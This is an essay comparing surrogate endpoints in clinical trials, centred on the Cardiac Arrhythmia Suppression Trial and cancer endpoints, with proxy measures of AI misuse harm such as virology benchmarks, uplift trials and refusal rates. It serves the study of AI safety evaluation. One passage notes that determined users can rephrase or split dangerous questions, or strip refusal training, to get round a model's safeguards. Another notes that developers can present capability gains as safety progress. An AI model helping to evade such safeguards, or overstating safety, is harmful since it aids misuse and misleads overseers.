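# Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials as an analogy for measuring harm from AI

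## Surrogate endpoints and the measures of AI harm that resemble them

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients, because it is faster, cheaper or safer to obtain. For example, a trial of a drug meant to prevent strokes may measure whether it lowers blood pressure. Surrogate endpoints have shortened many trials. They have also led regulators to approve drugs that improved the measurement but did not help patients or killed some of them.

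People who study harm from artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on substitutes. Nobody can run a study in which an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, so researchers ask the model virology exam questions and draw conclusions about epidemics from its answers. Medical researchers have decades of experience judging when such conclusions hold.

### Terms from clinical trials

A trial tests an *intervention*, such as a drug or, in the AI cases, access to a model or a safety measure that a company applies to one. In a *randomized controlled trial* (RCT), researchers assign people by chance to receive the intervention or not, so that they can attribute differences in outcome to it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, defines a clinical outcome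 as one that reflects how a person feels, functions or survives. A trial that counts strokes or deaths has a *clinical endpoint*. A *surrogate endpoint*, or surrogate, is a measure that investigators use in place of that count because they expect it to predict the benefit or harm they care about.

Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate endpoint. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a new trial can measure systolic pressure alone because enough earlier trials have shown that lowering it lowers the risk of stroke. Those trials were needed because the higher rate of stroke among people with high blood pressure doesn't show whether a drug that lowers the pressure also prevents strokes. For this reason, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, ran their regression across randomized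 trials, using each trial rather than each patient as a data point.

A trial can be much smaller if it measures blood pressure instead of strokes. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that 1 patient in 100 has a stroke each year and that a drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. A one-year trial needs about 22,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level. If the same drug lowers systolic pressure by 10 points, and pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15, a trial needs only about 35 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the drop in pressure.

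Time matters as much as numbers, because each additional year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) distinguishes surrogates that can be measured sooner than the outcome from those that are measured at the same time but are cheaper or less of a burden on the patient. Sometimes measuring the clinical endpoint would be unethical. Researchers cannot expose volunteers to anthrax to see whether a vaccine works, so regulators accept antibodies in the blood as a surrogate. This is the medical reason for using a surrogate that most resembles the situation in AI.

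US regulators sort surrogates by the evidence behind them. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* one has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little trial data, and the FDA may provisionally approve a drug based on it while the manufacturer runs a further trial. A *validated* one has strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. According to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, a report from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, about 60% of the new drugs that the United States approved over the past 20 years relied on surrogates, yet most surrogates lack strong evidence that they predict real benefit. Validation in one setting may not hold in another. The FDA warns that some therapies improved a validated surrogate in one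 setting but turned out useless or harmful in another, usually because they had other effects that the surrogate did not capture.

### A ladder of measures for one harm

The *target harm* of an AI measure is the real-world harm that people use the measure to learn about. One example is an outbreak that someone deliberately causes with a model's help. People could measure several things between a quick test of the model and the outbreak itself, each closer to the harm and harder to measure than the last.

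| Measure | What researchers record | Why the next measure could come out differently |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of virology questions that the model answers correctly | Correct answers to separate questions may not add up to a workable plan |
| Expert grading of a plan | Specialists' marks for a plan that the model wrote | A sound plan may defeat a person without manual skill, materials or patience |
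| Trial of people with and without AI | How far volunteers get on a safe stand-in task | The volunteers are not malicious, and the safe task is not the dangerous one |
| Observed misuse | Attempts that companies or police detect | Most attempts may fail, and the one that succeeds may escape notice |
| The outbreak | Illness and death | This is the target harm |

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks or questions on which software or human graders score AI models. It is cheap to run, and anyone can repeat it on the next model, though expert grading costs more. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Specialists in that role judge the answers without anyone trying to use them.

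A trial with human participants can estimate *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools available to them. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate it by dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. If people with a search engine complete 10% of the steps in a task and people with the model complete 30%, the uplift is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model and some succeed with it, the ratio has no finite value, and they treat this as a sign of a new capability. They also want the model tested alone, since a participant may merely have passed on its output. Active Site, a research organization, has run a trial of this general kind with novices in a laboratory.

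A human uplift trial is closer to real misuse than a multiple-choice test is, but it is still a substitute, because the organizers cannot recruit terrorists or hand out dangerous pathogens. Benchmark scores are supposed to predict the trial's result, which is in turn supposed to predict misuse, so the trial is both a surrogate and an outcome that other surrogates stand in for. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as both. Because models change faster than anyone can rerun a large human study, they propose a regression that estimates uplift from benchmark scores, and they call that regression a surrogate. They also ask whether performance on a safe task predicts performance on the dangerous task it replaces. Before anyone extends a result to the dangerous task, they want the safe task to explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, a modest bar that could leave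 nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

Some measures in medicine are also both outcomes in their own right and predictors of other outcomes. One example is exercise tolerance in heart failure, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists as an *intermediate clinical endpoint*. Patients care about being able to walk upstairs, and investigators use exercise tolerance to predict survival.

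Two measures can each correlate well with a third and still be uncorrelated with each other. Suppose that, across many models, benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 with the results of human trials, and the trial results correlate at 0.7 with misuse. Most researchers would be pleased with either figure, but together they allow any correlation between benchmark scores and misuse from about −0.02 to 1. The scores could therefore be useless as a guide to misuse even if both figures are correct.

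Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found such "proxy chains" to be a common weakness. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. In 166 of the benchmarks the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, and only 36 distinguished levels of severity. They also added one further link to the chain for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. On one benchmark it refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and requests for hateful or toxic content (95.1%). Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of each type that the model did not refuse by how often such requests occur in a large collection of real conversations. They estimated about 1 self-harm answer and 7 hateful or toxic ones per 100,000 queries. These estimates are still frequencies of answers, and measures higher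 up are needed to determine how many of the answers would hurt anyone.

### Releasing a model and applying a safety measure

Developers use these measures to make two decisions, each about a different intervention. When a company considers releasing a model, the intervention is access to the model, and the question is whether access raises harm. The right comparison is a world in which people still have search engines, textbooks and older models. When the company has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, or has added a filter that blocks them, the intervention is that safety measure, and the question is whether it lowers harm compared with the same model without it.

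A score can be useful for deciding whether to release a model but misleading for judging whether a safeguard has made the model less dangerous. Suppose that, over several generations of models, those with higher virology scores also gave novices more uplift. A company might then reasonably use the score when it decides on a release. If the company trains its newest model to refuse virology questions, the score collapses, but the knowledge is still in the model. Whether the danger also falls depends on whether a determined user can rephrase the questions, break them into innocent-looking parts, or remove the refusal training. The earlier relation between score and uplift may not hold here, because it came from models that differed in knowledge.

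Refusal rates may help in comparing two safeguards on the same model, but they show little about whether releasing that model adds danger. A model too weak to design a weapon poses no danger of that kind, even if it never refuses. Vaccaro and colleagues note that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety.

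Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that the risk of relying on a score when changing an AI product, such as by revising a prompt or switching models, depends on the class of changes and the outcome in question as well as on the score. On that view, one can't judge whether a benchmark is valid without knowing the intervention.

### False reassurance and false alarm

A bad surrogate can lead to false reassurance or a false alarm. In deciding whether to release a model, false reassurance means that test scores show no added danger although the model adds some. A false alarm means that the scores look frightening although people with the model would do no more harm than people with a search engine. For a safety measure, false reassurance means that harmful answers become rarer in tests while misuse continues as before, and a false alarm means that tests show no improvement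 from a measure that would have prevented harm. Medicine's best-known surrogate failure, the heart-rhythm drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), was a case of false reassurance.

For the gravest harms, Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they would reverse some habits of behavioral science. They want uplift studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and they reject "no significant difference" as grounds for calling a model safe. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect of concern. That threshold seems high, because a trial of that size could easily miss a doubling, which might be enough to worry about if the harm is an epidemic. False alarms can also do harm by keeping a useful tool from doctors and biologists, and developers who have seen several warnings come to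 nothing may discount the next one.

Rarity pushes the error toward false reassurance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result is worth when testers try to provoke harmful answers and get none. Let one hypothesis be that the model gives a harmful answer at rate *p*, and the other that it does so at half that rate. After *n* independent prompts without a harmful answer, the odds of the worse hypothesis shrink by the factor

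[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and *p* at 1 in 100, the factor is about 0.07, so a person who began at even odds would then give the worse hypothesis a probability of about 7%. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 44%. Shrinking the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when *p* is 1 in 100 and about 4.6 million when it is 1 in a million.

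This arithmetic concerns harmful answers, which sit near the bottom of the ladder. Kaur therefore adds a condition from the theory of surrogate endpoints, that a proxy supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population in question. Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the surrogate, but it cannot satisfy this condition.

### Who has drawn the analogy

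The Surrogate Science Project makes the widest claim, treating surrogates as one methodological problem across medicine, business, economics and AI. It gives three examples from AI. Developers use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead of people to grade outputs. Safety researchers test remedies on "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately induced fault. They also treat a model's written reasoning as a stand-in for the computation that produced its answer.

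Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that benchmark data alone can never show whether a proxy outcome reflects a clinical one, however good the benchmark is.

Companies have a commercial motive for using surrogates in product testing. Live experiments on users are slow, so companies want to know which changes they can release on automated scores alone. Schultzberg borrows from clinical statistics the requirement that effects on the score predict effects on users across many past changes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat an LLM's grades of chatbot replies as surrogates for what users value. They warn that uncorrected grades can reverse the ranking of two systems, which they call a new form of the "surrogate paradox". In medicine, this paradox occurs when a treatment improves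 the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* used GPT-5's ratings as the gold standard, and those ratings are themselves a surrogate for what users value.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines scores for how an AI agent went about a task. Five LLM judges scored 1,255 attempts at writing software tests, and the study tested whether their scores helped predict a hidden quality check when the visible result and the cost were already known. The four smaller judges' scores made no detectable improvement to the prediction. The largest judge's scores improved it by 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination.

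The explicit literature thus consists of about half a dozen papers, dated December 2025 to November 2026, and one project. Much of it uses data on chatbot replies and software tests to assess whether products are good, and little of it is about whether models cause harm. A few related works are easy to confuse with it. *SurroPilot* (2026) uses an LLM to evaluate medical surrogates. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, is about whether improving a metric will keep improving the thing it represents, and uses a model based on the steam-engine governor.

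There is far more research on the validity of AI tests in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) draws on 373 studies to survey scores that can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. But the usual checks, as Schultzberg describes them, test whether an automated grader agrees with human graders or whether a benchmark ranks models as people do. Neither shows whether an intervention that changes the score will change the outcome.

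## Arrhythmia suppression and the trial that overturned it

In the 1980s, cardiologists could show that certain drugs made the heartbeat more regular, but they could not show that patients who took them lived longer. They still prescribed the drugs because they had what seemed like good reasons at the time.

### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack often scars the heart muscle and damages its electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular premature beats, extra beats in which the lower chambers contract before they have filled. Most people don't notice these beats, but the Holter monitor, a recorder that patients wear for a day, let doctors count them. Doctors found that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly.

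Other evidence also supported suppressing the beats. This correlation held after researchers accounted for how badly the heart was damaged. Some patients happened to be wearing a monitor when they died, and the recordings showed that an extra beat could set off a rapid rhythm that broke down into ventricular fibrillation, in which the chambers quiver and pump no blood. In laboratory tests, drugs could block rapid rhythms that doctors had provoked with electrical stimulation. Each step in the argument had some evidence behind it, but no trial had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives.

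The FDA accepted arrhythmia suppression as a surrogate endpoint and approved encainide and flecainide, which slow the heart's electrical signal by blocking the channels that carry sodium into its cells. More than 200,000 people a year took such drugs.

### A warning that went unpublished

In 1980 a British group began a small trial of lorcainide, a drug of the same class. They gave it to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Nine patients died on lorcainide and one on placebo. John Hampton, one of the investigators, recalled in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (James Lind Library, 2015) that the difference did not particularly worry them. The overall death rate was about what they had expected, they knew that small trials can produce odd results, and they had not named death as an outcome in advance. By the rules of the time, an unplanned finding was only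 a hypothesis for a later study. Several journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993.

The published paper described lorcainide as an effective antiarrhythmic. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, calculated that a difference in deaths this large would occur by chance alone only about 1 time in 100. They also questioned the finding on heart rhythm. At six weeks, 2 of 24 patients on lorcainide had severe arrhythmia, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, but these figures left out everyone who had died or withdrawn.

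They used an invented trial to show how misleading it can be to compare only survivors. Each arm has 100 patients, half of whom begin with severe arrhythmia. The drug kills all 50 of these patients, while on placebo 25 of the 50 survive and still have arrhythmia. In each arm, 10 of the 50 patients who begin without severe arrhythmia develop it, and none of the 50 die. Among survivors, 20% on the drug and 47% on placebo now have severe arrhythmia. The drug appears to suppress arrhythmia only because it killed the patients who began with it.

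Other evidence of harm was accumulating. Hampton cites a 1988 review of 14 trials of antiarrhythmic drugs in which the odds of early death were about a third higher on the drug, with a margin of error from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase. The next year, a review of eight hospital trials found a statistically significant increase. Hampton thinks that pooling the trials as they came in could have helped to prevent tens of thousands of early deaths.

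### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Institutes of Health organized the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which was large enough to detect a difference in deaths. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a Holter recording to check whether the drug suppressed the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed entered the main trial, where investigators randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. By March 30, 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the first phase, and 1,727 of them (75%) had reached the main trial.

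This design favored finding a benefit from suppression, because everyone in the main trial had already responded to a drug. The investigators also expected a benefit. According to DeMets's lecture slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, they set a formal statistical boundary for stopping the trial if the drugs proved beneficial, but only an advisory one for harm.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989. Over an average of 10 months, 56 of 730 patients on those drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the *Preliminary report* (1989). That is about one extra death for every 22 people treated. Thirty-three patients on the drugs had died of arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo, although the drugs were supposed to prevent these events.

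In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators' full report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo to arrhythmia. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure, chest pain and nonfatal rapid rhythms were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for danger through these milder problems would have seen nothing unusual.

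The investigators did not know how the drugs killed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives one plausible account, in which the drugs slow the electrical signal most in tissue that is short of blood. A slowed signal can circle back into muscle that has had time to recover, setting off a new, self-sustaining rhythm. If so, the drugs removed one trigger of fatal arrhythmia while making the heart more prone to it.

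The trial continued with moricizine alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators changed the protocol to enroll patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia, who should have had more to gain from treatment. They enrolled people whose hearts pumped poorly and who had had a heart attack within the past 90 days, and they allowed a higher dose. They also added a placebo group to the opening phase. In the original trial everyone had taken a drug during that phase, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths that occurred in it.

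In the first two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of those not taking it. The investigators stopped the trial early, partly because of this difference and partly because they saw little chance of a long-term benefit. In the long-term phase, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), arrhythmia caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

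### A good sign in a patient and a bad target for a drug

Researchers later compared 1,778 patients from both trials whose extra beats had been easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats had been hard to suppress. The first group was 41% less likely to die of arrhythmia or have a cardiac arrest (relative risk 0.59). Heart failure and earlier heart attacks were less common in that group, but its risk was still 34% lower after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

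So suppression was a good sign in a patient, even though the drugs that produced it raised the death rate. The most likely explanation is that patients whose hearts were healthier to begin with responded better to the drugs. A cardiologist who kept careful records in 1985 would have seen that patients whose extra beats disappeared on flecainide outlived those whose beats persisted, and could have taken this as proof that the drug worked. The records would have been accurate, but they compared treated patients only with each other, and the harm shows only when treated patients are compared with untreated ones.

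Trials of other treatments separate the effect on extra beats from the effect on deaths. Amiodarone, which acts on several kinds of channel in heart cells, suppresses extra beats well. In a Canadian trial in survivors with frequent extra beats, the American College of Cardiology's *Canadian Amiodarone Myocardial Infarction Arrhythmia Trial (Pilot)* (2010) reports suppression in 85% of patients after two weeks on the drug and in 27% on placebo. The drug roughly halved deaths from arrhythmia and resuscitated cardiac arrests. But as DiMarco, in *Amiodarone Post MI-Canada*, points out, total mortality fell by only 1.2 percentage points a year, which was not statistically significant. A European trial of 1,486 patients had a similar result. Deaths from arrhythmia fell by 35%, yet 103 patients died on amiodarone and 102 on placebo. One pooled analysis put the fall in total deaths at 13%. Another,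 of more than 8,000 patients, found no significant fall, according to Lane and Tinker (2017) in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?*

Judging drugs by their effect on arrhythmias can also lead to the opposite error of rejecting an effective treatment. Around 1980, Hampton's group lost interest in beta-blockers, which dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart, because they did little to reduce arrhythmias after a heart attack. Large trials later established that beta-blockers reduce deaths.

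An implanted defibrillator stops a dangerous rhythm with a shock when one occurs, but does not suppress extra beats. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reported 15 deaths among 95 high-risk patients with the device and 39 among 101 on conventional treatment. In a later trial in people who had recently had a heart attack, there were 12 deaths from arrhythmia with the device and 29 without it, but 50 deaths from other causes with the device and 29 without it, and overall survival did not improve. Death from arrhythmia was a poor surrogate for death from any cause in that trial, even though it sounds like a clinical endpoint.

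| Treatment after a heart attack | Effect on extra beats | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | Suppressed in those who entered the main trial | 7.7% died, against 3.0% on placebo |
| Moricizine | Suppressed in those who entered the long-term phase | More deaths in the first two weeks, no later benefit |
| Amiodarone | Strong suppression | Fewer from arrhythmia, little or no change in the total |
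| Beta-blockers | Little or none | Fewer |
| Implanted defibrillator | None | Fewer in one high-risk group, no change soon after a heart attack |

These treatments differ in many ways and the trials enrolled different patients, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, a treatment's effect on extra beats doesn't help identify which treatments save lives. Statisticians would say the trial-level association is missing.

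### Four routes to failure

In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead and used CAST as a leading example.

The surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. If scarring in the heart causes extra beats and separately causes death, suppressing the beats does not treat the scarring. Similarly, lowering a fever does not necessarily cure the infection.

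The disease may also kill in several ways, with the treatment preventing only the one that involves the surrogate. Amiodarone comes close to this pattern. It reduced deaths from arrhythmia, but patients kept dying of heart failure and new heart attacks, and total deaths hardly changed.

A treatment can work without affecting the surrogate, or while affecting it too little to detect. Beta-blockers and defibrillators worked this way, so judging them by extra heartbeats would have wrongly suggested that they were ineffective.

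Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process. This is the most natural reading of CAST if the sodium-blocking drugs did create new arrhythmias. This failure is also the hardest to foresee, because studying the disease does not reveal what else a new drug does.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test that would rule out most of these failures. In words, once someone knows what happened to a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the outcome. DeMets writes it as

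P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. The left side is the probability of the outcome given both the surrogate and the treatment, and the right side is its probability given the surrogate alone. If they are equal, the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T).

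To check this, a statistician runs a regression that predicts the outcome from the treatment, then adds the surrogate and sees whether the treatment still contributes to the prediction. The check needs a trial that has already measured the outcome. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain another weakness in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. Investigators randomly assign the treatment, but they can't randomly assign the surrogate, because it occurs afterward. Patients whose extra beats vanish may differ from the others in ways that also affect survival, as the comparison of easy and hard cases suggests. A surrogate can therefore pass the check even if the drug doesn't work through it.

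The criterion carries over easily to an AI safeguard. Let Z be a filter that a company adds to a chatbot, S the share of dangerous requests that the chatbot answers in tests, and T the harm that users then do. The equation fails if the filter changes T other than through S. For example, the filter might lead determined users to switch to a model that nobody monitors, and the tests would not measure that effect.

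### The surrogate paradox in numbers

CAST is the standard example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment does harm while improving a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes. A small invented case shows how easily this happens.

Suppose 1% of patients whose extra beats are suppressed die each year, compared with 2% of other patients. A drug suppresses the beats in 90% of those who take it, while the beats go away on their own in 10% of patients on placebo. The drug also has a direct toxic effect that adds 3 percentage points to the yearly risk of death for everyone who takes it. With 1,000 patients in each arm, these invented rates give the following results.

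| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Beats suppressed | 36 of 900 die (4%) | 1 of 100 dies (1%) |
| Beats not suppressed | 5 of 100 die (5%) | 18 of 900 die (2%) |
| All patients | 41 of 1,000 die (4.1%) | 19 of 1,000 die (1.9%) |

Patients whose arrhythmias are suppressed do better in both arms, and the drug suppresses them in far more patients than the placebo does, but the drug also more than doubles the death rate. Suppression here lowers a patient's risk of death by 1 percentage point, and the drug achieves it in an extra 80 of every 100 patients, so the average risk falls by 0.8 points. The drug's direct effect then raises the average risk by 3 points. Any direct harm above 0.8 points would have outweighed the benefit.

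Suppression of extra beats fails Prentice's criterion as a surrogate for survival. Among patients whose extra beats are suppressed, 4% die on the drug and 1% on placebo, so the treatment still affects the risk of death after the surrogate is known. Only a trial that counts deaths can show this, and it would need about 940 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten in each arm would be plenty to show that the drug suppresses extra beats, so a company that stopped there would have a clear result in favor of a drug that increases deaths.

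Besides a direct harmful effect, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list two other sources of the paradox. Something else, such as the general health of the heart, may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, creating a correlation that need not hold when a treatment changes the surrogate. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another. For instance, a drug might suppress harmless extra beats in patients with sound hearts but have no effect on the dangerous ones.

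Statisticians have tried to estimate the risk of the paradox in a trial that has measured only the surrogate. One method compares the effect on the surrogate with the effect on the outcome in each past trial, then calculates how likely a new trial is to combine a benefit on the surrogate with harm on the outcome. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend this method to subgroups of patients. Even when the two effects are strongly correlated, the risk can be considerable if the treatment's average effect on the outcome is small. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, drop the assumption that the relation between surrogate and outcome is the same in the new trial as in past ones, and calculate how often the paradox results when it differs. Both methods need data from completed trials that measured the outcome.

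### Bad reasoning or bought evidence

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what to conclude from CAST. In 2012, Jeremy Howick used it to argue that doctors should distrust reasoning from mechanisms, such as inferring that a drug saves lives because it suppresses extra beats that can lead to fatal arrhythmia. In Howick's view, the body is too complicated for such inferences to be reliable, and randomized trials provide better evidence.

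Holman (2019), in *Philosophers on drugs*, replies that this leaves out how the belief spread. Bernard Lown, the cardiologist who did most to promote the suppression theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Leefmann (2021), who adopts Holman's history in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, recounts that the FDA and drug companies held a conference to decide what evidence the drugs would need for approval. Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist supported by several of the companies, led the expert panel and kept critics of the theory from getting a proper hearing. The panel chose suppression as the endpoint, and the FDA accepted it although several of its staff said suppression was not enough to show that the drugs helped patients. Companies then had favorable studies published several times over and paid doctors to try out the drugs, and Leefmann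 calls the result manufactured certainty.

Holman argues against Howick that if doctors had been reasoning from the mechanism, CAST should have put them off all drugs that work in a similar way. Instead, sales of a related drug, Mexitil, rose by 45% in the following year, after its maker wrote to thousands of doctors with instructions for switching patients to it. The increase does look like a result of marketing, but it is also consistent with doctors still believing in suppression and deciding that encainide and flecainide were just the wrong drugs for it. CAST's own investigators continued the trial with moricizine.

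The lorcainide trial fits neither account well. Hampton's group had run a randomized trial and counted the deaths. They ignored the result because they had already decided that heart rhythm was the outcome to measure, not because a company pressed them to. Holman argues persuasively that commercial pressure explains much of why so many patients took these drugs, but a surrogate can also mislead people with no commercial interest. Howick has since moved toward Holman's position, writing in a later paper that the powerful forces shaping medical evidence need to be addressed "as a priority".

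### How far the result reaches

The investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether their results applied to other patients. But guidelines later advised against flecainide and related drugs in nearly everyone with structural heart disease, a broad term that covers thickened heart muscle, inherited disorders and narrowed but stable arteries.

Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* that no data supported this extension. CAST's patients were unusual by today's standards. According to Karakasis and colleagues, most had had a heart attack within the previous month, only about a fifth had a normally pumping heart, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen their arteries. They were also taking the drugs for extra beats that hardly bothered them. Doctors now mostly prescribe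 flecainide for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that can make people feel quite ill, so patients have more to gain from it.

Newer studies have conflicting results. In one, 9.1% of patients with stable coronary disease died within three years on flecainide, against 19.3% on other rhythm drugs. In another, patients with obstructed arteries had nearly four times the rate of death or other serious events on drugs of flecainide's class as on sotalol, an alternative. Neither study assigned treatment at random, a weakness shared by the earlier evidence that made suppression look protective. Doctors have been taught since 1989 that flecainide is dangerous in damaged hearts, so they will tend to give it to their healthier patients, and that alone could account for much of the lower death rate in the first study.

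Karakasis and colleagues therefore treat the favorable results as a reason to run new trials, but not yet to write new prescriptions. One randomized trial, FLECA-ED, is comparing flecainide with amiodarone in patients with coronary disease. It tests whether the drugs restore a normal rhythm during an episode of atrial fibrillation, so it will not show whether years of treatment are safe.

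## Tumor shrinkage, delayed progression and survival

CAST showed that one surrogate failed for a few drugs. Cancer researchers have run enough randomized trials to measure how well a surrogate predicts survival across many drugs, and their answers range from hardly at all to almost perfectly.

### What cancer trials measure before patients die

The main clinical endpoint in cancer trials is overall survival, the time from randomization until death from any cause. Investigators often use endpoints they can measure earlier. *Tumor response* means that scans show a tumor has shrunk by a set amount. *Progression-free survival* is the time until the tumor grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. After surgery to remove the tumor, *disease-free survival* is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. For patients who take drugs before surgery, a *pathological complete response*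 means that a pathologist finds no cancer left in the removed tissue.

*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) classifies progression-free survival as a surrogate because patients feel nothing when a tumor crosses the progression threshold. The paper reports that the FDA approved drugs for 83 cancer uses between 2009 and 2014 and based 55 of those approvals on surrogates, 31 on tumor response and 24 on progression-free survival.

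The main attraction of surrogate endpoints is that they can shorten trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for early HER2-positive breast cancer, in which tumors carry too much of a growth-promoting protein called HER2. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, but 13 years for a fifth to die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time.

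Survival can also be hard to interpret. Patients whose tumors grow usually move on to other drugs, so how long they live depends on the whole series of treatments. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the reasons for using surrogates. Another advantage of tumor response is that tumors rarely shrink without treatment, so investigators can credit the shrinkage to the drug even in a single-arm trial, in which every patient takes it. They can't credit survival to the drug in such a trial, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived without it.

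### One point for each trial

Buyse and colleagues describe a test with two levels. The first is *individual-level association*, the degree to which patients who do better on the surrogate also live longer. Researchers often express this as a *hazard ratio*, the rate at which an event such as death occurs in one group divided by the rate in another. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that the event occurs half as often in the first group over any short period. Researchers can make this comparison with any set of patient records, whether or not the patients were in a randomized trial.

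The second level is *trial-level association*, which asks whether drugs that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more. For each randomized trial, researchers calculate the drug's hazard ratio on the surrogate and its hazard ratio on survival. They take logarithms, so that halving a risk and doubling it count as equal and opposite effects, and plot one point for the trial. If *x* is the effect on the surrogate and *y* the effect on survival, they then fit a line through all the trials:

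*y* = *a* + *bx* + *e*,

where *e* is the distance of a trial from the line. The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in *y* that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Var(*e*) / Var(*y*).

A value of 1 means that every trial lies on the line, so the effect on the surrogate gives the exact effect on survival, while a value of 0 means that the effect on the surrogate gives no information about the effect on survival. Schultzberg adopted this requirement for AI products.

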